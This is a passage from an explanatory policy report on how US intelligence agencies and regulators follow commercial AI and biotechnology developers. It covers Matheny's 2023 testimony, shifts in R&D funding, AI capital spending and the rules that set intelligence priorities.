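# Commercial AI and biotechnology, intelligence priorities, and government monitoring of private developers

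## The 2023 warning to Congress and what it means

Private companies do much of the most advanced work in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, mainly to sell products. Governments rely on intelligence agencies to warn them of dangers abroad and on regulators to oversee industry at home, but both may learn late, or never, what a company has built. Jason Matheny briefly described this problem to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives on 28 February 2023.

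Matheny spoke as president and chief executive of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for the US government. He had earlier directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the intelligence agencies, and had served on the White House staff. According to The Cipher Brief's short profile, *Jason Matheny*, he had also co-founded two biotechnology companies.

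Matheny, in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, singled out AI and synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of genes, organisms and biological parts. With synthetic biology, he warned, a state, a group or one person could build new viruses able to kill many millions of people, on purpose or by accident. With AI, attackers could make new cyber weapons and spread disinformation on an unprecedented scale. He gave four reasons why both technologies are hard for intelligence agencies:

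- Commercial developers often drive the work, and they frequently fall outside US collection priorities, meaning the topics and actors on which the government most wants its agencies to gather information.
- The technologies usually advance faster than the government can change its policies or reorganise itself.
- Judging them takes expertise that sits mostly in the private sector and has rarely played any part in national security.
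- They lack the usual intelligence signatures, the observable traces that tell analysts what an activity is. Analysts therefore struggle to separate benign work from malicious work, or deliberate misuse from an accident.

Matheny offered no figures or cases to support any of the four points. Eight days later, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) repeated them to the Senate's homeland security committee, with some changes of wording and about AI alone. He now placed commercial developers outside "our national security frameworks". This is a broader claim than saying they are outside collection priorities, because such frameworks can include regulation and export controls as well as spying. He added that the missing signatures prevent anyone from attributing misuse with certainty.

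His six recommendations to the House committee were these:

1. Give emerging technology, and above all AI and synthetic biology, more weight in the documents that steer the agencies. The main one is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified ranking that, as the intelligence scholar Walsh notes, the President signs off.
2. Adopt a strategy for science and technology intelligence that greatly expands collection and analysis on the main public and private actors in authoritarian states. A survey of what other departments and allies need, and are not getting, could shape it.
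3. Build the capacity to carry out that strategy. Agencies, university laboratories and companies would agree to share information, and hundreds of leading private-sector scientists and engineers would obtain security clearances so that they could advise the government.
4. Produce National Intelligence Estimates (the agencies' formal joint judgements) and net assessments (comparisons of rivals' strengths) on worldwide trends in both fields. These would cover foreign organisations' investments, capabilities and supply chains, and the risk that someone misuses their technology.
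5. Share classified science and technology intelligence with allies that have strong technology industries. Matheny named the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea.
6. Publicise authoritarian governments' violations of norms and treaties on technology, with a process for deciding which secrets to declassify for that purpose.

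These proposals competed with other priorities for limited staff and money. RAND (2023) described the session as an open panel with leaders of other research organisations, and *Think Tank Leaders Recommend Top Focus Areas for House Intelligence Committee*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, shows how widely their concerns differed. Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council spoke about Russia's war in Ukraine and the need for longer-term analysis. John Walters of the Hudson Institute wanted a focus on drug trafficking. Richard Haass of the Council on Foreign Relations warned against any major overhaul of the agencies. Amy Zegart of Stanford University came closest to Matheny's subject when she called for a new agency for open-source intelligence, which draws on public or purchasable material such as commercial satellite images.

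On AI, the executive branch has since taken up several of Matheny's ideas. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis on foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness. He also told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies, and directed officials to work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Matheny's proposal was limited to AI in authoritarian states, while the order covers foreign AI in general but leaves out synthetic biology. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence backed a smaller step on biology in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its bill would have the Director determine which agencies could use anonymised biological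 data and intelligence on foreign biological threats, and pass the material on to them.

### The agencies and the technologies

The US "intelligence community" consists of 18 organisations. *Members of the IC*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists two independent agencies, the CIA and ODNI itself, which coordinates the rest. Nine others belong to the Defense Department, and seven, including the FBI and the Treasury's intelligence office, belong to other departments. Most serve a branch of the armed forces, specialise in a method such as intercepting signals, or support a parent department. None exists chiefly to follow commercial technology. The Director requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence keeps nearly all further detail of the budget in a classified annex,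 so outsiders cannot see what share of the effort is devoted to following AI or biology companies.

Intelligence agencies collect information from sources such as human informants, intercepted messages, satellites and published patents, then analyse what it shows. Photographing a new data centre is collection, and judging what kind of AI model the building could produce is analysis. A government can fail to collect information on a company, or it can hold information that nobody on its staff can interpret.

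The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) distinguishes general awareness of what science and industry are doing, which many technically trained people can supply, from intelligence on adversaries' science, which takes specialised tradecraft. It argues that the intelligence agencies cannot get a full picture from their own sources and need a steady supply of knowledge from laboratories, universities and firms.

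A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the label passes to newer models as the field advances. Developers create such a model by training it: computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts or acts well on a very large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the most common design, engineers use a rule of thumb:

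training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Developers cut the training text into word fragments called tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments care about this figure because an outsider can sometimes estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. But it only measures input. Two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do, and a developer can improve a model after the main run.

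The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress asked in 2022 to study the field, argued that AI, engineering and automation are likewise turning biology from a field of discovery into a field of design. Its report *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind tool that scientists have used to predict the shapes of hundreds of millions of proteins. To turn a design into physical DNA, a researcher sends the sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code, to a supplier that builds the molecule chemically and ships it. The researcher can then put the DNA into a living cell. For many purposes, nobody needs a sample of the organism the sequence came from, which helps vaccine makers but could also help someone rebuild a dangerous virus.

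### Foreign companies and American ones

Intelligence agencies monitor private developers abroad, while monitoring those at home falls mainly to regulators, because the law tightly restricts intelligence work on Americans and their firms. The agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources, take photographs and buy information without a company's consent, but they cannot make it answer questions. Regulators can compel answers where a legislature has given them that power, but otherwise the government has to ask companies to cooperate. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports, for example, that an executive order of 2 June 2026 calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access.

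Matheny's proposals follow this division closely. He recommended more collection on companies in authoritarian states when he addressed the House committee, and on companies in "adversary states" when he addressed the Senate committee. In both sets of proposals, American companies are partners who would share information and lend experts. He raised domestic oversight only before the Senate committee, and the tools he proposed were regulatory. He suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI, along with requirements to track where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for.

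Matheny's proposals for expanded collection did not cover leading developers in the United States, which he told the Senate led the world in AI. His warning about commercial developers still applies fully to them, at least in its broader Senate wording. Companies in friendly democracies also fall outside the proposed collection, and US regulators have limited reach over them, although the worldwide estimates in his fourth recommendation could cover them.

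Some companies also have ties to both China and the United States. NSCEB describes BioMap, a life sciences and AI firm founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, with offices in Beijing, Suzhou, Hong Kong and Palo Alto. It also cites a 2024 trade group survey in which 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese companies for at least part of their manufacturing. These US companies therefore hold some of the information that the US government wants about Chinese biotechnology.

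The bill that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved would separate intelligence work more firmly from domestic policy by limiting the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. But *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton also took charge of discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. He now has a leading role in both intelligence and domestic policy, under two very different sets of legal powers.

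### What would count as evidence

Only part of Matheny's claim about collection priorities can be checked publicly. Anyone can check whether companies lead the two fields by looking at who builds the strongest models and who pays for the research. The ranking of priorities is classified, so the rest of the claim depends on indirect signs: testimony from people with access, orders to raise a topic's priority, and cases where officials learned of an advance from a company's announcement. The National Academies committee concluded in 2022 that the agencies do not give science and technology "the priority it merits", though it also noted that the subject has high priority among them. Both can be true, because a topic may rank high while no one is assigned to a particular company. The 2026 order to prioritise foreign AI is weaker evidence, because a president can order agencies to do what they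 already do. Proof that an agency had understood a foreign company's work well before its release would count against Matheny's claim.

One way to test the claim about speed is to compare the time between major advances with the time it takes a proposal to become a working rule. Matheny's own proposals are a fair first case. The White House issued its current order on foreign AI more than three years after he spoke, and that order rescinded an earlier national security memorandum. Slow lawmaking alone does not prove the claim, however, because a general rule that stayed useful through several generations of models would not need to keep pace with each one.

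Where the specialists work is a separate question from whether the government uses their expertise. Numbers of hires and clearances bear on both, but a more demanding test is whether government staff can evaluate a model or a laboratory's work without relying on the developer. The National Academies committee found the agencies' ties to outside scientists insufficient, partly because security concerns make it hard to tell potential partners what the agencies need. Four years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported repeatedly hearing of a gap in engaging leading US AI firms about foreign espionage, and it favoured faster clearances or one-time briefings for leading researchers. That suggests the problem outlasted Matheny's warning. Government tests that regularly caught dangers the developers had missed would be good evidence that the problem was easing.

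Testing the claim about signatures requires comparing dangerous projects with similar harmless ones. A plant that enriches uranium for a bomb requires unusual equipment and can leave telltale particles. The test is whether anything comparable distinguishes a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, or a data centre training a tool for cyberattacks from one training a coding assistant. Genetic engineering is a partial counterexample, because it can leave detectable traces. IARPA's FELIX programme looks for them, and according to AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, it contributed to the intelligence community's first public statement that the virus behind COVID-19 was not genetically engineered. But many harmless organisms are engineered too, and testing requires a sample, which investigators may obtain only after a release. If other traces are equally ambiguous,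 giving AI and biology a higher priority would bring the agencies more images and intercepts without helping them identify the dangerous projects.

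## Why companies lead in AI and biotechnology

Companies lead in AI and biotechnology mainly because investors expect the results to make money and will invest more than any government has offered for the same work. The spending figures for AI almost fully support this part of Matheny's warning, but in biotechnology, public money still pays for much of the basic science.

### Who pays for American research

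Research and development (R&D) covers basic research, which is done to gain knowledge with no particular use in mind; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which uses knowledge to create new products or processes. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, has records of who has funded R&D since 1953. The table combines the long series in NCSES's *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance and Funding* with the latest estimates from its *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Amounts are in 2017 dollars.

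| Year | Federal share | Business share | Federal funding | Business funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 67% | 31% | $78 billion | $36 billion |
| 1980 | 47% | 49% | $76 billion | $79 billion |
| 2000 | 25% | 69% | $92 billion | $256 billion |
| 2010 | 31% | 61% | $141 billion | $277 billion |
| 2024 | 19% | 75% | $148 billion | $592 billion |

Federal R&D funding nearly doubled in real terms between 1964 and 2024, while business funding grew about sixteenfold. As a share of GDP, federal funding fell by two-thirds, from 1.86 percent to 0.63 percent. Starting in 1964 somewhat exaggerates the fall, because spending on the space race was then near its peak. But the government already funded more than half of American R&D in 1953, before the space race began.

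According to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026), federal money drove advances in technology for several decades after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the private sector followed. NCSES's tables imply that in 1964 companies carried out 57 percent of federally funded R&D, and that federal money covered more than half of companies' total R&D. By 2024 the first share had fallen to 19 percent and the second to less than 5 percent. An agency that pays for a project can demand progress reports and inspect the work. As companies came to pay for their own research, officials lost control over it and a routine way to monitor it.

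### How AI companies pay for their growth

The commercial cycle in AI starts with expected revenue. A company persuades investors that customers will pay for future models, then raises money or uses profits from older businesses to pay for chips, data centres and researchers. It trains a more capable model, which attracts more customers, and their payments support a larger round of spending.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The research firm CreditSights estimated that roughly 75 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 would go to AI, according to the technology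 news site Silicon Canals. For these four, that would be about $540 billion.

Much of the money goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. That three-month profit exceeds the $44.6 billion that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, committed to R&D in all of fiscal year 2024, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24*. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

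Customers are buying what this capacity produces. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 percent. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years and might reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years.

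But Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the quarter, meaning they spent more on capital than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell 70 percent, to about $62 billion. Investors can lose patience with such spending. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped almost 13 percent in a day despite the cloud results, partly because growth in its search business had slowed.

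Two features of the market sustain spending on AI before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. Silicon Canals points out that each company fears a shortage of computing capacity more than a surplus, so they all build at once. Nvidia has also invested heavily in companies that develop AI models and build data centres, which IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* describes as circular financing. When a supplier helps fund its own customers, some of its sales are weaker evidence of outside demand. A loss of confidence could therefore slow AI development quickly without any government deciding to slow it.

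Government money enters this cycle mainly at the start and the end. Public grants pay for early research and help train scientists, and agencies later buy finished products. In between, companies raise the capital, choose the projects and decide how large a model to train. The government is a fairly small customer, too. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By comparison, Google alone spent $51 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026.

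These costs keep the number of leading developers low. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 percent the year before. Deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and the list includes models far from the frontier. Industry's lead is clearer at the frontier, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered the strongest public models in late 2026. University researchers still contribute ideas and test other people's models, but they cannot pay for a training run at this scale.

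### Comparison with the Manhattan Project

The US Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the usual example of the state leading a technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts its cost at $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. That is about $36 billion in current dollars, according to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo*. If the estimate of $540 billion for AI in 2026 is right, four companies are spending as much every three and a half weeks as the whole Manhattan Project cost.

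The American economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so a fairer comparison uses shares of GDP. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. Berg and Ho (2025) calculated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that the same share of the 2025 economy would be about $122 billion. The four companies' AI spending is still more than four times that amount, although some of it goes to sites outside the United States. Most of it buys capacity both to serve customers and to develop new models, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single military goal.

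The larger difference is in who knows about the work. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the Manhattan Project, and the government was the only customer for the bomb. Senior officials did not need intelligence on the project because they ran it. State leadership did much less to keep Congress informed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions, and in 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the work. With commercial AI, executive officials can depend on what companies choose to tell them, much as Congress depended on the War Department in 1944.

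The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho assumed such a programme would pool the computing resources that private companies already have. They estimated that this step alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, putting it about a year ahead of the existing trend.

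### Biotechnology's smaller firms and cheaper tools

The basic tools of biotechnology have become cheap enough for small companies. The US National Human Genome Research Institute found that the cost of sequencing, or reading, a human genome at the centres it funded fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, roughly the pace associated with computer chips, it would still have been more than $70,000 in 2022. The price of gene synthesis, or writing DNA, has fallen more slowly, from several dollars per letter in the early 2000s to around ten cents by the end of the 2010s, or about $100 for a gene of 1,000 letters.

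A start-up can do useful work with a few scientists, rented laboratory space and DNA ordered by post. Opentrons, a New York company that makes laboratory robots and AI software to run them, raised $40 million in a funding round that Chittum listed in October 2026. At the time, Google's capital spending was about $40 million every two hours.

According to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), American companies spent $136 billion on R&D supporting biotechnology in 2023, compared with $65 billion on R&D supporting AI. These figures predate most of the AI boom and largely exclude purchases of data centres, but they show that biotechnology companies do not lag in research. Biotechnology spending is spread over many more firms and projects, and little of it goes to anything resembling a giant AI training run.

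Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, prefer software. US firms attracted 60 percent of the world's $354 billion in venture investment in 2024. About two-thirds of the US share went to critical and emerging technologies, a government category that includes AI and biotechnology. Software firms received more than 80 percent of that portion, according to the National Science Board, so biotechnology firms shared the rest with makers of chips, quantum computers and other hardware.

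Commercial development is also slower in medicine. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, and most candidates fail in trials. A small company may never sell a product itself. Its founders raise enough money to show that a drug candidate is promising, then license it or sell the firm to a large pharmaceutical company, which pays for the late-stage trials and has the sales force. NSCEB, the biotechnology commission, worries that pressure for quarterly earnings discourages companies from more ambitious work.

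Contract laboratories make this division of labour possible. A company can design a molecule, pay one contractor to test it in cells and animals, and pay another to manufacture it. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company and one of the largest contractors, had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue in 2023. It makes essential ingredients for drugs against leukaemia, obesity and HIV. Expanding production from a laboratory to an industrial plant remains expensive, and NSCEB wants the federal government to build a network of shared facilities because the United States has too few.

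The industry therefore has thousands of places where someone might make a discovery and far fewer that can manufacture it in quantity. Contractors learn something about the work of many clients, which makes them valuable to a government trying to follow the field. They can also be useful to a foreign government. NSCEB accuses WuXi AppTec of having passed American intellectual property to the Chinese government.

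### What companies keep secret and what they publish

Companies hide research when a rival could copy it. The law protects a trade secret for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the information does not become public. A patent instead requires the inventor to publish the method in return for exclusive rights, usually for twenty years from filing.

Drug companies rely heavily on patents because a competitor can buy a pill and analyse what is in it. AI developers have more to gain from secrecy because customers usually use a model over the internet, where they see its answers but not its parameters or training data. Publishing research can also help a competitor. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI withheld the model's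 size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Since then, companies have also had to worry about spies and criminals stealing their models, and some delay releasing entire models.

Companies also have commercial reasons to disclose some of their work. Scientists want credit for what they do, so a company that lets them publish can recruit better people. Publishing test results helps to sell AI models, as publishing trial results helps to sell drugs. Engineers at rival companies also swap technical information informally. Research by Eric von Hippel, cited in *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report on the intelligence agencies, suggests that all the companies gain from this.

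Google DeepMind had to balance these interests with AlphaFold 3, the successor to its tool for predicting the shapes of proteins. The company published a paper on the system in May 2024 but withheld the code. Many scientists objected that they could not check the results, and six months later the company released the code for non-commercial use.

Companies tell investors a lot about their finances but very little about their capabilities. In October 2026, Google said that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter had gone to servers and networking equipment. Meta said that its Muse AI was costly to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. An intelligence analyst could use such statements to estimate how much computing power a company will have, but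 not to learn what the company was training or what its next model could do.

Patents are a better guide to biotechnology than to AI. Patent offices usually publish an application eighteen months after filing, which is a short time in drug development but long enough for an AI company to replace its models more than once. Patent counts can also mislead. Inventors in China received three-quarters of the world's international AI patents in 2024, by the National Science Board's count, yet American companies had the strongest models.

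Governments thus learn about commercial research mostly when companies see a benefit in making it public. The National Academies committee found that in many areas the US government had no better access to private technology than ordinary consumers or even foreign adversaries. Medicine is a partial exception because a drug company must give regulators its trial data before it can sell a new drug, but this rule does not cover what else the company's laboratory could make.

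### What the government still contributes

Funding totals obscure the federal government's continuing role as the largest funder of basic research. In 2023, businesses paid for 88 percent of experimental development, according to NCSES. They paid for 35 percent of basic research, compared with about 40 percent for the federal government. The federal share of basic research has fallen from an average of 70 percent between 1961 and 1970, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy.

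Companies have good reason to leave basic research to others. AAU, an association of American research universities, points out that a firm cannot easily stop competitors from using a general discovery, so applied work offers a clearer return. AAU's members depend on federal grants and have an interest in this argument. However, the Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* cites work by Federal Reserve economists who credited government-funded R&D with a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War.

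Biology depends on this support more than AI does. Instrument Business Outlook's *New Report Details Higher Education Science R&D Spending* reports that American universities spent $66.8 billion on life-science R&D in fiscal year 2024. The federal government was the leading source of university research money overall. Public funders also supplied data that companies could not easily have gathered alone. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, largely with public grants.

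Federal support for research is shrinking in places. R&D commitments by the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, fell from $52.5 billion to $48.8 billion in fiscal year 2024, and NCSES reported that most agencies expected further declines in 2025. NSCEB has asked for at least $15 billion in public money for biotechnology over five years, with the stated purpose of drawing in more private capital. Companies would still lead under this plan for a stronger federal role, which would provide about $3 billion a year, compared with the $136 billion that companies spent in 2023.

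As a customer, the government has influence mainly in defence. The National Science Board reports that the Defense Department accounted for 80 percent of federal R&D commitments to businesses in fiscal year 2024. Officials can set requirements for a fighter aircraft that no one else will buy. They have less leverage over a company that already sells its AI models to the public, because it has other customers and can turn down a contract whose terms it dislikes.

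China's government is more closely involved in its commercial sector. NSCEB says that subsidies and state investment give leading companies cheap capital, and notes that BioMap, the Chinese life-sciences AI firm, signed an agreement with a government-owned Hong Kong fund in 2024 to launch a programme for start-ups. Chinese officials may learn more about a company they help finance. The same ties make it harder for American analysts to judge whether a Chinese company is working for its customers or for the state.

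Early public funding can still give American agencies insight into new technology. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, worked with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that developed Spark, open software for analysing very large data sets. The project led to a substantial company and gave the agency an early understanding of the technology, according to the National Academies. The agency gained this understanding by supporting unclassified university research before there was a product to protect. It has no comparable access to a model that a company designs, pays for and trains on its own.

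## How intelligence priorities are set and where companies fall

A government usually has to devote intelligence effort to learning what a foreign company keeps private. US agencies ration that effort through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The framework's rankings are secret, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, has made public three versions of Intelligence Community Directive 204, which sets the rules for producing them. The rules do not exclude companies, but a question about a company passes through several people before anyone collects information, and any of them may have good reason to drop it.

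### The rules for ranking topics

ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007) describes the basic design. The President approved a list of intelligence topics, and officials then assigned each relevant country or non-state actor a priority under each topic and recorded the results in a matrix. The table compares this version with ODNI's 2015 replacement and 2021 revision, both titled *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*.

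| | 2007 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the top priorities | The President, after a cabinet-level review | The President and national security adviser, through guidance | The President and national security adviser |
| Who proposes the rest | Intelligence officials, who gather requests from policy, military and law enforcement users | Cabinet secretaries, agency heads and intelligence managers | The same people, with an expert for each topic who settles competing proposals |
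| How often officials revise it | Twice a year | Yearly, with quarterly reviews | Through routine reviews, with no set interval |

In all three versions of the rules, the Director of National Intelligence gives final approval to the priorities and can change them between reviews. Since 2015, the rules have also given a formal say in them to cabinet secretaries whose departments need intelligence support, which favours departments that already know what to ask for.

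John Ratcliffe, then Director, signed the 2021 version two weeks before the end of the first Trump administration. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, he removed a passage relevant to commercial targets. Under the 2015 version, officials had to weigh how the exposure of electronic eavesdropping might harm US commercial, economic and financial interests, among others. ODNI said the Obama-era policy behind this requirement remained in force, and nobody explained why Ratcliffe had removed the passage.

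President Biden then set a slower schedule for the guidance at the top of the system. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) required senior National Security Council officials to update it at least every two years. Between updates, the Director could raise any item to Priority 1 for up to 180 days in response to an emerging threat or a crisis. Several generations of AI models can appear in two years, so if a company becomes important between reviews, raising its priority before the next one depends on someone asking for an exception.

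Current practice may differ from all of these documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists the 2021 text as the latest public version of Directive 204, but ODNI notes on its own list of directives that it is reviewing its policies to align them with the President's instructions.

### How the ranking steers money and collection

Agencies apply the ranking through a system of codes. Under the 2021 rules, every collection requirement (a formal request for information) and every programme of analysis carries the code of a priority in the framework. ODNI keeps the resulting reports in a central library and uses them to check how well agencies cover the priorities. The Director reports on this coverage to the President every year. Agencies also consider the priorities when they plan their budgets. The Federation of American Scientists called the framework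 "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence.

ODNI measures the agencies against the priorities on the list, so a lack of reports about a company does not count as a failure if neither the company nor its field is ranked.

Even Congress has trouble seeing how closely intelligence spending matches the priority ranking. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the House intelligence committee complained in 2026 about a "significant" amount of funding that the agencies had not documented in their budget papers. Only one of the 18 intelligence organisations had ever received a clean financial audit.

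A high ranking also does not give an agency the means to act on it. An agency could put foreign biotechnology near the top of its list and still employ nobody who can judge a gene sequence. Gray and Lungulescu (2022) argued in *The Intelligence Community Is Missing a Unified Set of Prioritized Intelligence Needs* that the agencies have no common way of ranking such gaps. Both are retired Air Force intelligence officers who work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government.

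In 2012, ODNI told agencies to identify their "critical intelligence needs", meaning gaps in what they could do. But it never fully developed the idea, and the agencies treated every need as critical. When they justified new systems, they mostly cited the priorities framework or the national intelligence strategy, so several competing projects could claim the same priority. Gray and Lungulescu proposed that the managers responsible for each region or subject rank their own gaps. ODNI would then merge the lists, assess the risk of leaving each gap open and send a single numbered list to its second-ranking official for approval.

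The paper's criticism is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts that the agencies have intelligence priorities but criticizes their planning of what to buy and build. It gives no figures for the money wasted and does not discuss commercial technology. Still, the problem it describes would affect a new subject most, because established ones already have staff and equipment.

### A question about a start-up

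A company can fall outside intelligence priorities even when officials have questions about it. Suppose a start-up in a country friendly to the United States announces a machine that makes much longer pieces of DNA than its competitors' machines can. An official in the US health department wonders whether a customer could use it to build a dangerous virus, and whether the company checks who its customers are.

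The official needs the department to become a customer for this intelligence. That means persuading senior colleagues to submit the question alongside the department's other requests, such as warnings of foreign disease outbreaks. Intelligence agencies will not pursue the question without a customer, and an official who rarely works with them may never think of asking.

If the department does ask, the topic expert has to find a place for the question in the matrix. Part of the matrix might look like this, with 1 as the highest priority and all the numbers invented:

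| Topic | Rival state | Terrorist group | Friendly country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| New biotechnology | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The start-up has no column of its own. The expert could add it as a non-state actor, since the 2007 rules used that term without limiting it to armed groups. Otherwise it takes the rank of its home country, which is low because the government there is friendly and has no weapons programme, though neither fact affects what the machine can do. The question can easily end up at the bottom of the list because it is not tied to a hostile state or armed group.

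If the expert gives it a middling rank anyway, someone then has to turn the official's worry into a collection requirement. A biologist would ask how long the DNA strands can be, how many errors they contain and who has bought the machine. Someone without that training might ask for information on the company's activities, and the agency could close the request after receiving a press release and a list of investors, without having learned anything useful.

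An analyst then receives whatever the collectors have found, perhaps some patent applications, job advertisements and sales records. These look like the records of an ordinary business because the company is one. The analyst can describe what the machine could do if misused but has no evidence that anyone plans to misuse it. Reports on groups that do plan attacks compete for the same readers. With no visible threat, the analyst may turn to other work, and the department may not renew its request.

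Everyone in this example made a defensible choice. The department could also answer some of the official's questions more easily by asking the company or its home government directly. But if someone used the machine to cause an outbreak, the agencies would begin studying the company only after the harm had happened, even though the Director could move the subject to the top of the list at once.

### What two reviews found

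Before Matheny testified in 2023, two official reviews had examined how well the agencies understood science. The House Intelligence Committee published one of them, *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, in 2020, after its technology subcommittee had studied the subject for 18 months. The subcommittee looked mainly at how the agencies develop and adopt technology, and much less at how they follow companies. It found that secrecy and a culture that "often punishes risk" held the agencies back, and it recommended that they invest in open-source intelligence and private-sector partnerships. It also noted that earlier commissions had made remarkably similar recommendations, and that legislators and other policymakers had given this advice too little attention.

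The subcommittee did discuss one company, Huawei, at length. The Chinese telecommunications firm had become the world's largest supplier of network equipment through ordinary commercial progress. The House committee had investigated it as early as 2012 because of concern that China's government could use the equipment for spying. A company can therefore attract official attention for years when people in government connect it with a rival state, but the start-up in the example has no such connection.

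In 2022, the National Academies committee addressed a subject closer to Matheny's. It found that intelligence work on science had traditionally focused on adversaries, but that the growth of commercial and academic research had greatly expanded what the agencies needed to follow. It saw a growing risk that a rival would surprise the United States. Some officials were already responsible for this work, including a National Intelligence Manager for science and technology. But the committee thought ODNI's director for the field had too limited a role, and it recommended a more senior officer who would report directly to the Director of National Intelligence.

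The committee also argued that scientific understanding spreads mainly through personal contact between experts. It recommended that the agencies send their specialists to conferences and pay for the travel. It based these judgements on two workshops, interviews and its members' professional experience. The committee did not measure how often the agencies had missed an important company, so its findings support Matheny's claim but don't show how large the problem was.

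### What Congress ordered in 2025

Congress, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), gave the agencies a set of detailed orders on biotechnology. The Act became Public Law 119-60 in December 2025 and includes the year's intelligence legislation. These sections bear most directly on whether anyone is following the field:

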